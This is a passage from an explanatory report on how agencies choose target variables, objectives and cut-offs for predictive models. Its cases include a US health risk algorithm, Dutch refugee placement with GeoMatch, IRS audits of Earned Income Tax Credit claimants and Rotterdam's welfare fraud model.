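The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it did not measure who received extra care afterwards.

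### What has changed since 2019

The published study did not name the software, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the top American health insurers declined to comment on it. Researchers now cite the case constantly, but *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026), a review, finds that they still often measure health by spending or use of services. Both measures are lower for vulnerable groups, who make fewer visits even when they are equally ill or worse. The review also describes a faulty formula in Britain, where doctors estimated kidney function with an equation that corrected for ethnicity. The correction could affect whether a Black patient qualified to see a specialist or receive a transplant.

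Recent work also casts doubt on the target that performed best in 2019. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that a recorded diagnosis can reflect a doctor's judgement or a clinic's resources as well as the patient's illness. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will also have fewer diagnoses. In the 2019 data, Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9). Some of their illnesses may therefore be missing from the records. If so, the true gap in need was larger than the published one.

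Developers can now look for this kind of fault before they build a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents a method called AEquity, which measures how easily a model can learn an outcome for each group of patients. In a test on the three targets from the 2019 study, AEquity identified the least biased one using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A small agency could run such a test, but someone must first choose the candidate outcomes to compare.

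A bigger change would be to rank people by expected benefit instead of need. The hospital in the 2019 study wanted to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the neediest. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* tested that assumption among people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients prioritised by predicted benefit made meaningfully fewer emergency and hospital visits than those prioritised by predicted risk. Staff reached similar shares of both groups, so the result did not come from choosing people who were easier to contact.

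Ranking by benefit tended to pick people at a turning point, such as a new diagnosis or a refused insurance claim, while ranking by risk tended to pick people with several long-established illnesses who were already in and out of hospital. The study compared cohorts of patients, so differences other than the ranking may explain part of the result. Its measure of success also has the familiar weakness of counting a visit as avoided when a patient needs a hospital but cannot get to one.

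### How practitioners put a target together

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare three targets because the hospital had recorded all three. Most developers have less to choose from. The 15 data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed worked by *bricolage*, a French word for making do with what is at hand. Guerdan and colleagues sort their methods into five:

- *Piggybacking* means copying a target from an earlier project. One interviewee, working on university admissions, proposed to predict whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so.
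- *Composing* means combining several outcomes. To measure "academic work ethic", one interviewee took the gap between students' school grades and the grades that their test scores would predict.
- *Swapping* means replacing an outcome that turns out to be a poor choice, as in the diabetes project that switched to kidney function.
- *Bridging* means training on a cheap outcome and checking it against a better one that is available for only a few people. One team used pupils' performance in an early online lesson to judge how well they could read, and checked this against test scores from the few schools that supplied them.
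- *Refining* means adjusting a definition until it fits. An interviewee who worked with vets' records went through 20 to 30 rounds with the vets to define each animal disease, and accepted that about a tenth of the labels would still be wrong.

Copying other researchers' choices saves work and makes results comparable, but it can also repeat their mistakes. One interviewee built a tool to mark school essays from one to six and adopted the accuracy measure that other researchers used. The model almost never gave a six, and some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get one.

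The work ethic measure has a different weakness, which is that a student whose grades fall short of her test scores may be ill or have an evening job rather than be lazy. Its designer trusted it partly because students who scored low on it later seemed readier to copy homework, but that is weak evidence for such a loaded label. Bridging is the most promising of the five for a public body. A benefits office, for example, could train a model on its reviewers' findings and test it on a small random sample of fully checked claims.

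Colleagues also have to accept the target. One interviewee had combined several measures into a score for students' engagement with a learning product. When the score did not rise after a new feature came out, engineers and managers doubted the score rather than the feature. The interviewee went back to a single outcome that colleagues regarded as "hard data", although the combined score was probably more valid.

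### When accuracy is easier to see than relevance

Software can now train a model for each candidate target in seconds, so a team no longer has to settle for the first one that works. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested whether this speed helps people choose better targets. They recruited 48 students who had some training in machine learning and gave them survey data on university students during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one task, participants had to find a target that represented "this student's mental health has suffered". They could use any of ten recorded answers or join two with "or", which made 55 candidates.

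All participants could see how well a model predicted each candidate, measured as the share of true cases that it found. The tool came in four versions, and each participant used two:

- The basic version gave no recommendations.
- The performance version put the most predictable targets first.
- The relevance version put the targets closest in meaning to the goal first, and displayed a relevance score.
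- The combined version put first the targets that no other candidate beat on both counts.

A language model produced the relevance score by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal. Its scores agreed with those of human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

People who used the basic or the performance version ended up with targets that were easier to predict but further from the goal. With the basic version, they tended to start with relevant targets and drift towards predictable ones as they saw accuracy rise with each attempt. Guo and colleagues call this "performance bias". Participants did not notice their own bias, and described their final choice as "moderately relevant" whichever version they had used. Showing them a relevance score largely prevented this drift.

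The participants were students who had 15 minutes for each task, and experienced caseworkers might be less swayed by a high accuracy figure. Still, the result is consistent with what Guerdan and colleagues found among working data scientists, who often set a minimum for accuracy but none for validity. However, a relevance score based on wording would not show that "cost of care" underestimates the needs of Black patients, because the phrase is close in meaning to "need for care".

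### Several good targets, different people

Sometimes no candidate outcome is clearly best. A hospital could defend predicting avoidable cost, because the programme works by preventing crises, but it could equally defend predicting active chronic conditions, because the nurses help patients manage them. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) offer a way to measure how much such a choice matters in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*.

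They start with one model for each target and put the predictions on a common scale. A combined score is then a weighted average:

score = w₁ × prediction₁ + w₂ × prediction₂ + w₃ × prediction₃

None of the weights can be negative, and they add up to 1. Giving one target all the weight is the same as choosing that target alone. For every possible set of weights, the programme takes the people with the highest scores until its places run out. *Multi-target ambiguity* is the share of people who would get a place under some sets of weights but not under others. People who would get a place under every set of weights are *stable*.

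In the example with ten patients, the two targets are need and cost. Three of the four places go to the same patients under both targets, namely the A patients with needs of 5 and 4 and the B patient with a need of 5. The fourth place goes to the B patient with a need of 4 if patients are ranked by need, and to the A patient with a need of 3 if they are ranked by cost, so two of the ten patients are ambiguous. If the two targets are combined in a weighted average, with each unit of need counted as $10,000, the sicker of these two patients gets the fourth place as long as cost has less than five sixths of the weight.

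Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied the method to a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released because they could not publish real medical records. Ambiguity across the three targets was nearly 5%. Keeping one target and switching between models that predicted it almost equally well changed the selection by slightly more than 2% for total cost and just over 1% for chronic conditions. In this data, the choice of target had at least twice the effect of the choice between models, where developers tend to spend their time.

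When the programme had room for the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were stable. A hospital can tell these patients, and those whom no weighting would select, that the decision did not depend on a debatable choice, but it cannot honestly tell the others this. If few of the selected patients are stable, Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that the agency should think harder about its target, or even about whether to use a model.

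They also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. These were 95% on chronic conditions, 5% on total cost and nothing on avoidable cost, and this combination still captured a reasonable share of all three outcomes. But the method assumes that every target on the list is worth including. If someone adds a poor proxy, people whom only that proxy would select will look like borderline cases, even though selecting them would be a mistake.

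Some agencies already combine targets. Allegheny County staff use the Allegheny Housing Assessment to help decide which homeless people to house first. It adds up the predicted chances that a person will, within a year, need inpatient mental health care, be booked into jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times. Adding the chances gives each outcome equal weight, which is itself a choice. A person who comes to serious harm on the street without reaching a hospital or jail would not be counted in any of the three outcomes.

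### Placing refugees by their chance of work

In the Netherlands, the choice of target affects where refugees live. The Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) places people with permission to stay in one of 35 labour market regions. In a pilot, it uses GeoMatch, a tool from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. GeoMatch recommends three regions for each family, based on how earlier refugees with similar characteristics fared in each region. Staff can add up to three more, and a separate official makes the final choice.

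There is a serious case for considering employment when placing refugees. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* cites several studies which found that refugees' first location affects how well they integrate. Until 2016, Dutch authorities divided refugees among municipalities by population, without regard to jobs. The Immigration Policy Lab (2019) tested its matching method on historical data and estimated that it could raise employment by 40% to 70% among refugees in the United States and asylum seekers in Switzerland. These gains are estimates, not results from placements made with the method.

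*GeoMatch*, the Global Compact on Refugees' page about the project, lists finding the best outcome measure among the project's main challenges. Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) worked with journalists to obtain 35 documents through freedom of information requests, and their *GeoMatch/MisMatch* describes the target the developers chose. The model predicts whether a person will have any job in any of the first 12 months after moving into local housing.

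The target therefore counts someone who works a single day as a success and a nurse who spends the year learning Dutch and getting her qualifications recognised as a failure. Alajak and colleagues point out that the Dutch statistics office's wellbeing monitor counts people as employed only if they work at least 12 hours a week for six months. The target also ignores pay, security and whether the job suits the person's skills. COA's *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, names taxable income as a second target, which would capture some of these factors, but the technical documents that Alajak and colleagues read mention only the chance of a job.

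The tool then combines the predictions for each family into the chance that at least one member will find work. Imagine a couple for whom the model makes these predictions:

| | Husband finds work | Wife finds work | At least one finds work | Expected number in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region North | 60% | 5% | 62% | 0.65 |
| Region South | 40% | 35% | 61% | 0.75 |

If the two chances are independent, the chance that neither finds work in North is 40% × 95%, or 38%, so the chance that at least one does is 62%. North scores slightly higher on the family measure, although the wife has almost no prospects there and the couple would probably do better in South. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, a summary of the research, makes the general point that the tool focuses on the person most likely to find work, usually the man.

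The training data also leaves out refugees who had moved to another region, because the developers could not tell which region to credit for a later job. The model therefore learns mostly from those who stayed. About a fifth of refugees in the Netherlands move, and some of them presumably leave because the first match was bad.

Employment within a year suits some of COA's aims better than others. The developers projected savings of €5.3 million a year from lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue, and even a short job contributes to those. This outcome is a weaker proxy for the "long-term and lasting success" that the technical documents give as a reason for choosing it. It doesn't measure language learning, children's schooling, health or living near relatives. COA notes that staff also consider a refugee's social network and wishes, so the final decision can account for some of what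 the target omits.

Alajak and colleagues worked from documents and had no data on how people fared after placement, so they show what the target omits but not that GeoMatch sends people to worse places than staff would choose alone. COA could use its existing records to train a second model to predict steadier work, such as the statistics office's 12 hours a week for six months, and count how many families would get a different recommendation. According to Utrecht University, COA plans to use GeoMatch on a large scale, while the researchers want it to stop until outsiders can properly audit the system.

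### Comparing targets before choosing one

An agency can make this kind of comparison before it commits itself to a target. The first step is to list at least three or four candidates, including some that nobody has recorded yet, so that convenience does not settle the matter. The second is to ask whom each candidate under-records. A hospital's list might look like this:

| Candidate target | Whom it is likely to under-record |
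|---|---|
| Total cost | People who get less care than they need |
| Avoidable cost | People who stay at home in a crisis, or live far from a hospital |
| Active chronic conditions | People whose illnesses no doctor has diagnosed |
| Blood tests and blood pressure | People whom nobody has tested |
| Benefit from the programme | Kinds of patients whom earlier programmes seldom enrolled |

Every row has an entry, so the hospital will not find a target without gaps. It can still look for candidates that under-record different people, or avoid one that under-records the group the programme most needs to reach. A tax agency faces the same problem if it predicts the errors its auditors will find, because that target under-records errors by taxpayers whose affairs are too complicated to audit. Staff should also ask whether their own past decisions have shaped the records, a problem known as decision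 dependency. For example, a patient may have low costs this year because the programme helped them last year.

Next, people who know the work, and if possible people the score will affect, should rank the candidate outcomes by how well they fit the goal. Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests they should do this before anyone sees an accuracy figure, and keep the ranking in view afterwards.

The developers can then train one simple model for each remaining candidate outcome, using the same people, and use each model to fill the same number of places. They should separate the people whom every model selects from those whom only some select, and count the people in each set by group. The second set deserves the most attention. Staff can compare its members on something that none of the models predicted, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with blood tests, and read a sample of their files side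 by side. In the example with ten patients, they would compare the file of a person with a need of 3 and a bill of $30,000 with that of a person with a need of 4 and a bill of $28,000.

If nearly everyone is in the first set, the agency can choose the target that is easiest to explain and maintain. If many places depend on the target, someone who answers for the programme should make the decision and record the reasons, the rejected targets and the people each of those targets would have selected.

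## Setting the objective and the cut-off

Agencies with the same records and equally good models can still act on different people because they use the predictions for different goals. An agency may want to find as many faulty cases as possible, recover the most money, achieve the highest hit rate, or save the most after paying its staff. Each agency also has to decide how many cases to act on.

### A choice between two tax returns

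Suppose a tax office has time to audit one of two returns. The first, the credit return, may contain $3,000 of tax credit that the taxpayer was not entitled to. The second, the business return, may contain $1,500 of overclaimed credit and $6,500 of other unpaid tax on income the owner left out. For simplicity, each return is either wrong by the full amount or entirely correct. The office puts the chance of an error at 90% for the credit return and 60% for the business return. It can check the credit return by letter for $25, while an examiner would need $400 worth of time to check the business accounts.

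| Objective | Credit return | Business return | Return the office audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest hit rate | 90% | 60% | Credit |
| Most overclaimed credit found | $2,700 | $900 | Credit |
| Most unpaid tax found, including credits | $2,700 | $4,800 | Business |
| Most money after audit costs | $2,675 | $4,400 | Business |
| Most money per dollar of audit costs | $108 | $12 | Credit |

Each sum in the second and third rows is the amount at stake multiplied by the chance of an error, so the business return is worth 60% of $8,000, or $4,800.

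Better information about the business return might not change the choice. If the office looks only for overclaimed credit, it would not choose the business return even if it were certain of the error, because $1,500 is less than $2,700. If it counts all unpaid tax, it would choose the business return whenever the chance of error was above 34%.

The last two objectives both sound like efficiency, but which is better depends on what the office is short of. If it is short of money and has many similar credit returns, it can spend $400 on 16 letters and find $43,200 on average. If it can only carry out a fixed number of audits, it collects more by choosing the business return. An audit that brings in twelve times its cost is still worth doing, so an office that always follows the ratio may leave uncollected a lot of tax that it could collect with a larger budget.

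### Audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, has faced this choice with the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports working people on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any part that exceeds the tax a person owes. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it in 2014 and received $2,122 on average. The maximum was $6,143, for a family with three or more children.

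*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns. It also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014 to avoid the problem of selective labels.

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. For each person they multiplied four figures:

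share of Black people with that first name × share with that surname × share living in that neighbourhood × Black share of the population

They did the same for non-Black people, then divided the first product by the sum of both products to get the probability that the person is Black. The method assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, so the researchers tested the method on taxpayers in North Carolina whose self-reported race they could find in voter records.

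They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. In the first, a person with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one:

Black audit rate = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here bᵢ is taxpayer i's chance of being Black, and Yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if not. This method partly mixes the two groups, so it tends to understate the gap. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a ratio of 2.9.

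The second method fits a straight line relating the audit rate to the probability that a taxpayer is Black, then compares the two ends of the line. It tends to overstate the gap, because a name or address can be linked to audits for reasons other than race, such as income. It estimated audit rates of 1.71% for Black taxpayers and 0.36% for others, a ratio of 4.7. In North Carolina the two methods erred in the expected directions, so the true ratio probably lies between 2.9 and 4.7.

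Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers. By the researchers' main calculation, this accounts for only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates. Unequal audit rates among claimants account for 70% to 73%, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. By the main calculation, the IRS audited 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. Deliberate unequal treatment is an unlikely cause, since software selects most of these returns without using race. Black claimants tended to underreport larger amounts, but this does not explain the gap, because the IRS also audited them more often than non-Black claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

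### Changing only the objective

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues took EITC returns that the IRS had audited at random, whose true errors they knew, and simulated four ways of ranking them for audit. In each simulation they "audited" the top 1.45%, the share of EITC returns that the IRS audited in 2014. Two of the rankings used the actual errors, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used a model trained on largely the same information the IRS has.

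| How returns are ranked | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual underreported tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model that targeted overclaimed credits came close to what the IRS did. When the researchers changed its target to all underreported tax, the gap reversed. Government documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who do not qualify for refundable credits, so this objective very likely explains much of the gap. However, the IRS keeps the details of its selection process confidential, and the simulation only approximates it.

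The mistakes found depend on the objective. Large credit errors usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. The child must normally have lived with the taxpayer for more than half the year, and someone who helps raise an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim them. About 27% of Black claimants made an error about a dependant, compared with 16% of other claimants, according to the first method. Lower marriage rates among Black Americans probably contribute to this difference.

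The largest errors come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. The credit is capped, but the income a person can leave out is not, so these returns come first when returns are ranked by all unpaid tax. Among Black claimants, 0.05% were in the top 1% of those who underreported business income, compared with 0.21% of other claimants.

An agency that looked only at its hit rate would not have noticed any of this, because the two models' rates were similar. Of the returns that the credit model selected, 89.1% contained some underreporting, compared with 90.2% for the model that counted all tax.

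### Revenue, cost and the model's own errors

The change of objective would also affect the budget. These are annual figures for the two predictive models, with the number of audits unchanged.

| | Looking for overclaimed credits | Looking for all underreported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Underreported tax found | $2,299 million | $4,109 million |
| Audit cost, based on ordinary audits | $13 million | $134 million |
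| Audit cost, based on the more thorough random audits | $113 million | $408 million |
| Returns with substantial business income | 3% | 93% |

By the lower estimate of costs, the IRS would spend another $121 million to find another $1,810 million, or about $15 for each extra dollar spent. By the higher estimate, it would find about $6 for each extra dollar. The credit model still has the better overall ratio, at $177 per dollar of ordinary audit costs compared with $31 for the alternative, because a letter about a child costs so little. As with the two invented returns, an agency that maximises the ratio would stay with credits, and one that maximises the total would switch.

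The IRS could not switch quickly, because business audits take more time and need more experienced examiners. When Elzayn and colleagues kept the share of audits going to business returns at its existing level, the model that counted all tax selected more Black claimants than before, but still fewer than the IRS did. The sums found in audits also differ from the money collected, because they do not account for appeals or debts that people never pay. In a mail audit, the IRS generally disallows a credit if the taxpayer does not reply. Some taxpayers who do not reply are entitled to the credit, and Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

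Part of the gap comes from the prediction model rather than the objective. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed the most credit, it would have audited Black taxpayers at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than others. The gap was 1.75 points with the researchers' predictions and about 1.95 points in actual audits. The models therefore exaggerated a real difference in credit errors. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check who a child's parents are, and the certificates of children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack the father's details. The researchers also found signs that the IRS could narrow the gap by adjusting the information it uses, without missing many more overclaimed credits.

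Still, there are reasons to look for overclaimed credits. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable tax breaks rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. Federal law requires agencies to measure such payments, and heavy auditing of the EITC dates from a 1997 deal in which congressional Republicans agreed to preserve the credit in return for stricter enforcement. But Congress does not require the IRS to prioritise credit errors over other unpaid tax.

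### Whether a return is wrong, or by how much

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used the same random audits to study taxpayers at all income levels. "Vertical equity" means treating people in different circumstances, such as different incomes, in appropriately different ways. The audits showed that errors become more common as income rises, and that the top tenth of earners make the largest errors. In 2014, however, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than anyone except people with incomes of nearly $1 million.

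The researchers compared models that predict whether a return understates tax by more than $200 with models that predict the amount. Each model selected 0.644% of all returns, or about 1.1 million a year.

| Model | What it predicts | Underreported tax found | Audits that find no error above $200 | Audit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, similar to the IRS's older method | Whether the return is wrong | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
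| Random forest, a more flexible model | Whether the return is wrong | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | By how much | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The model with the best hit rate, 96.5%, found the least money. Almost all the people it selected had lower-middle or middle incomes, and none were in the top fifth. High earners' errors are larger but harder to predict, so selecting the most certain cases leaves them out. When the same kind of model predicted the size of the error instead, audit rates rose fairly steadily with income.

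But about 260,000 people with nothing much wrong on their tax returns would face an audit each year, instead of 40,000. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how an audit affects them. A wealthy person's audit can be long and intrusive, but a poor family may wait months for a refund it needs for rent.

Black and colleagues also tried adding standard fairness rules to the flexible model that predicts whether a return is wrong. One rule required people with errors on their returns to have the same chance of an audit at every income level. It moved some audits towards higher earners, but too few to the very top, and reduced the tax found to $0.7 billion. Changing the target variable worked much better than constraining a model with the wrong target.

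The gain disappeared when the researchers fixed the budget at $125 million instead of the number of audits. An audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. The audits selected by the model that predicted amounts soon used up the budget and found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for those selected by the model that predicted whether a return was wrong.

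The researchers then ranked returns by predicted gain per dollar of cost. Nearly all the audits went to people on low incomes, whichever model made the predictions. Audits chosen this way also found up to $21.1 billion, because an agency can do many more audits when each one is cheap. That sum is probably too high, because it combines errors found in almost line-by-line examinations with the cost of much quicker audits.

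Audits of poor people are cheap partly because the IRS chose to conduct them by mail and to rule against people who do not reply. Black and colleagues cite a study by John Guyton and others of mail audits of the EITC, in which the IRS ruled against up to 75% of the people it audited because they had not replied, had not received the letter or had sent too little evidence. Choosing audits by return on investment takes those low costs as given and directs more audits at the same people.

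### What the IRS has changed

In a May 2023 letter to the Senate Finance Committee, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel acknowledged the racial gap and said he was "deeply concerned". The Washington Times (2023) reported that the agency might choose audits by "broader tax issues" rather than EITC claims. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) confirmed the study's general findings and announced initial changes to how it selected EITC returns. Its tests suggested that the changes would raise the return on investment and narrow the gap. Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants* quotes a further IRS promise to cut mail audits of several refundable credits substantially in the 2024 financial year.

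The IRS did reduce its examinations of returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's watchdog for tax administration, also says that the IRS had developed and tested two new selection models. The IRS had no results yet, and TIGTA recommended that it set up a process for monitoring them. According to FedScoop's *IRS’s AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*, the Government Accountability Office examined the Dependent Database, the IRS's main tool for choosing EITC returns, and found no evidence that the agency had ever comprehensively reviewed the tool's rules and filters.

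The IRS can do fewer EITC audits without changing what they look for. If it halved the number and kept the same mix of people, the audit rate would fall from about 3% to 1.5% for Black claimants and from about 1% to 0.5% for other claimants. The gap would shrink from two percentage points to one, but Black claimants would still be three times as likely as others to be audited.

The IRS also has fewer people to carry out complicated audits. Williamson and Chen (2026), in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*, report that it lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion that financial year. With fewer trained examiners, letters about credits become more attractive, whether or not the agency considers them fair. In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS tax audits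 hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

### How many cases to act on

The imaginary benefits office flagged 100 of 1,000 applications because it had only enough reviewers for 100. Suppose it could hire more. It has 70 faulty applications to find, and the further it goes down the ranking, the fewer it finds for each extra review.

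| Applications flagged | Problems found | Overall hit rate | Hit rate among the cases added in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | 52% | 52% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 28% |
| 200 | 55 | 28% | 15% |
| 400 | 65 | 16% | 5% |

If a review costs £50 and finding a problem saves £500, a review pays for itself when the chance of a problem is above 10%. Of the four sizes in the table, the office should choose 200. Going from 200 to 400 reviews would cost another £10,000 and save only another £5,000, even though the overall hit rate for 400 reviews is 16%, which is still above 10%.

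So far the office has counted only its own costs. Suppose each blameless applicant it flags loses £50 through delay and time spent finding documents. A review is then worth doing only if the chance of a problem is above 18%, and the office should stop at 100 reviews. A manager whose bonus depended on the hit rate would stop at 50 and miss 44 of the 70 problems.

When staffing sets the cut-off, the same score can lead to a review one year and not the next. Whether the office flags someone also depends on who else applied that month. This may be unavoidable, but the office should not tell people that a flag means their application exceeded a fixed level of risk.

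Moving the cut-off can also change the mix of groups on the list. In the tax study, Black EITC claimants tended to underreport larger amounts than others, but non-Black claimants were overrepresented among the very largest errors. An agency that tested a broad list for racial differences but then had money for only a small part of it could therefore get the direction of the gap wrong.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

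So far the agency has always started with the highest score and worked down. Moon and Guha compare this strict ranking with weighted shares, which give each category of people a fixed part of whatever is available.

Under strict ranking, suppose there are B places, a category has n people, and the categories above it have U people in total. A person's chance of a place is:

- 1, if U + n is no more than B, because there is room for the whole category
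- (B − U) / n, if the places run out partway through the category
- 0, if the categories above have already used up all the places

Under weighted shares, a category with weight w receives w/W of the places, where W is the sum of all the weights. A person's chance is:

min(1, wB / (nW))

The "min" caps the chance at 1 if a category has more places than people. In the simplest version, which Moon and Guha use, the spare places go unused.

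The earlier housing example had 300 families in three tiers of 100. The tiers had 80, 50 and 20 families from group A, and 20, 50 and 80 from group B. The table adds a system of weighted shares that gives the tiers 50%, 30% and 20% of the homes.

| Homes | Strict ranking: A and B housed | A's chance relative to B's | Weighted shares: A and B housed | A's chance relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
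| 200 | 87% and 47% | 1.9 times | 79% and 55% | 1.4 times |
| 150 | 70% and 30% | 2.3 times | 59% and 41% | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 53% and 13% | 4 times | 39% and 27% | 1.4 times |
| 50 | 27% and 7% | 4 times | 20% and 14% | 1.4 times |

With weighted shares, the ratio stays the same as homes become scarcer, because every tier loses the same proportion of its homes. Under strict ranking, the ratio rises until only the top tier gets homes. The gap in percentage points is a poor guide. With weighted shares, it falls from 40 to 20 when the number of homes drops from 100 to 50, so an official who watches only the gap would think the cuts had made the system fairer, although A families are still four times as likely to get a home.

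Moon and Guha also ran the comparison on shelter data from a large North American city, supposing that the city put families ahead of single adults. Refugees were more likely than other homeless people to be in shelters as families. With enough permanent housing for 5% of the shelter population, strict ranking would house about 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else. The difference is about one percentage point, but it makes refugees 26% more likely to be housed. Giving families 70% of the housing and single adults 30% would reduce that advantage to 13%.

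Weighted shares house fewer of the families ranked as most in need, which these ratios don't show. With 100 homes in the example, strict ranking houses all 100 families in the top tier, while weighted shares house 50 of them and give the other 50 homes to families in lower tiers. That is a serious loss if the tiers measure need well, but it matters less if they rest on a doubtful proxy, because some families in the lower tiers may need a home just as badly.

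The agency could also combine the two, for example by giving the first 50 homes to the top tier and dividing the other 50 by the same weights. It would then house 75 of the 100 families in the top tier, and group A's chance of a home would be about 2.3 times group B's, compared with 4 times under strict ranking.

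## Checking what the records measure

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an agency's records measure what they are meant to measure. But an agency knows outcomes only for the people it looked into, some records count officials' actions rather than other people's, and a decision can change the outcome that staff later record. The usual accuracy tests rely on the same records, so to find these faults an agency needs information that the training data often lack, such as a random sample, a log of patrol hours or a note of what staff decided in each case.

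### People whom nobody checked

The Dutch city of Rotterdam looked for welfare fraud with a model trained on *selective labels*, which are outcomes known only for the cases that someone chose to investigate. In 2017, the city began using the model, which came from the consulting firm Accenture, to score all of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients based on 315 facts about each person. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), officials referred the top tenth of the ranking for investigation, and on average investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores.

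The investigative journalism group Lighthouse and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data. Their findings appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, half of whom it had found in breach of the rules. The share among all recipients may differ, because the city had picked only some of these people at random. It had picked others after anonymous tips or in checks on a whole category, such as all the men in one postcode. The city declined to give details of how it had selected the people in the data.

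The journalists explain the danger with a hypothetical city that checks men at random and women after tips or hunches. Suppose the city pays benefits to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a tenth of each group has broken a rule, and 40% of the tips are right.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 200, at random | 100, after a tip |
| Found in breach | 20 | 40 |
| Rate in the training data | 10% | 40% |
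| True rate in the whole group | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these labels will rate women as four times as risky as men. That rating would be accurate for women someone has reported, but the city would use the model to score every woman on benefits.

The records of checked cases put almost no limit on the true rate. If none of the 900 unchecked women had broken a rule, the rate among women would be 4%, and if all of them had, it would be 94%. To narrow this range, the city could check 100 of the 900 at random. It would find about seven breaches, which suggests about 63 among all 900. With the 40 it already knew about, that makes 103, or about 10% of all the women. Allowing for chance in a sample this small, the true rate would probably lie between 7% and 16%, far below the 40% in the training data.

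Rotterdam's data included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched their share of recipients. Yet in the journalists' tests, being young raised a person's score more than any other attribute. If the city had chosen the 52 at random and found half in breach, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for 880 people. The uncertainty is greater still if the city investigated those 52 because something had already looked wrong.

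The label also covered both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud. Rotterdam itself said that many breaches happen because the law makes recipients report small changes in their finances or living situation immediately, through a process many of them do not understand. People who read Dutch poorly may well make more of these mistakes, and the model could then treat weak Dutch as a sign of fraud. People who had not passed the city's language requirement were almost twice as likely as those who had to be in the top tenth of risk scores, and parents were slightly more than twice as likely as people without children.

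To see how such traits add up, the journalists took the record of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list where the riskiest people come last. They changed the record to a woman's, then added two children, a recent separation and trouble paying bills. The altered record ranked about 28,700th, past the cut-off of 27,000.

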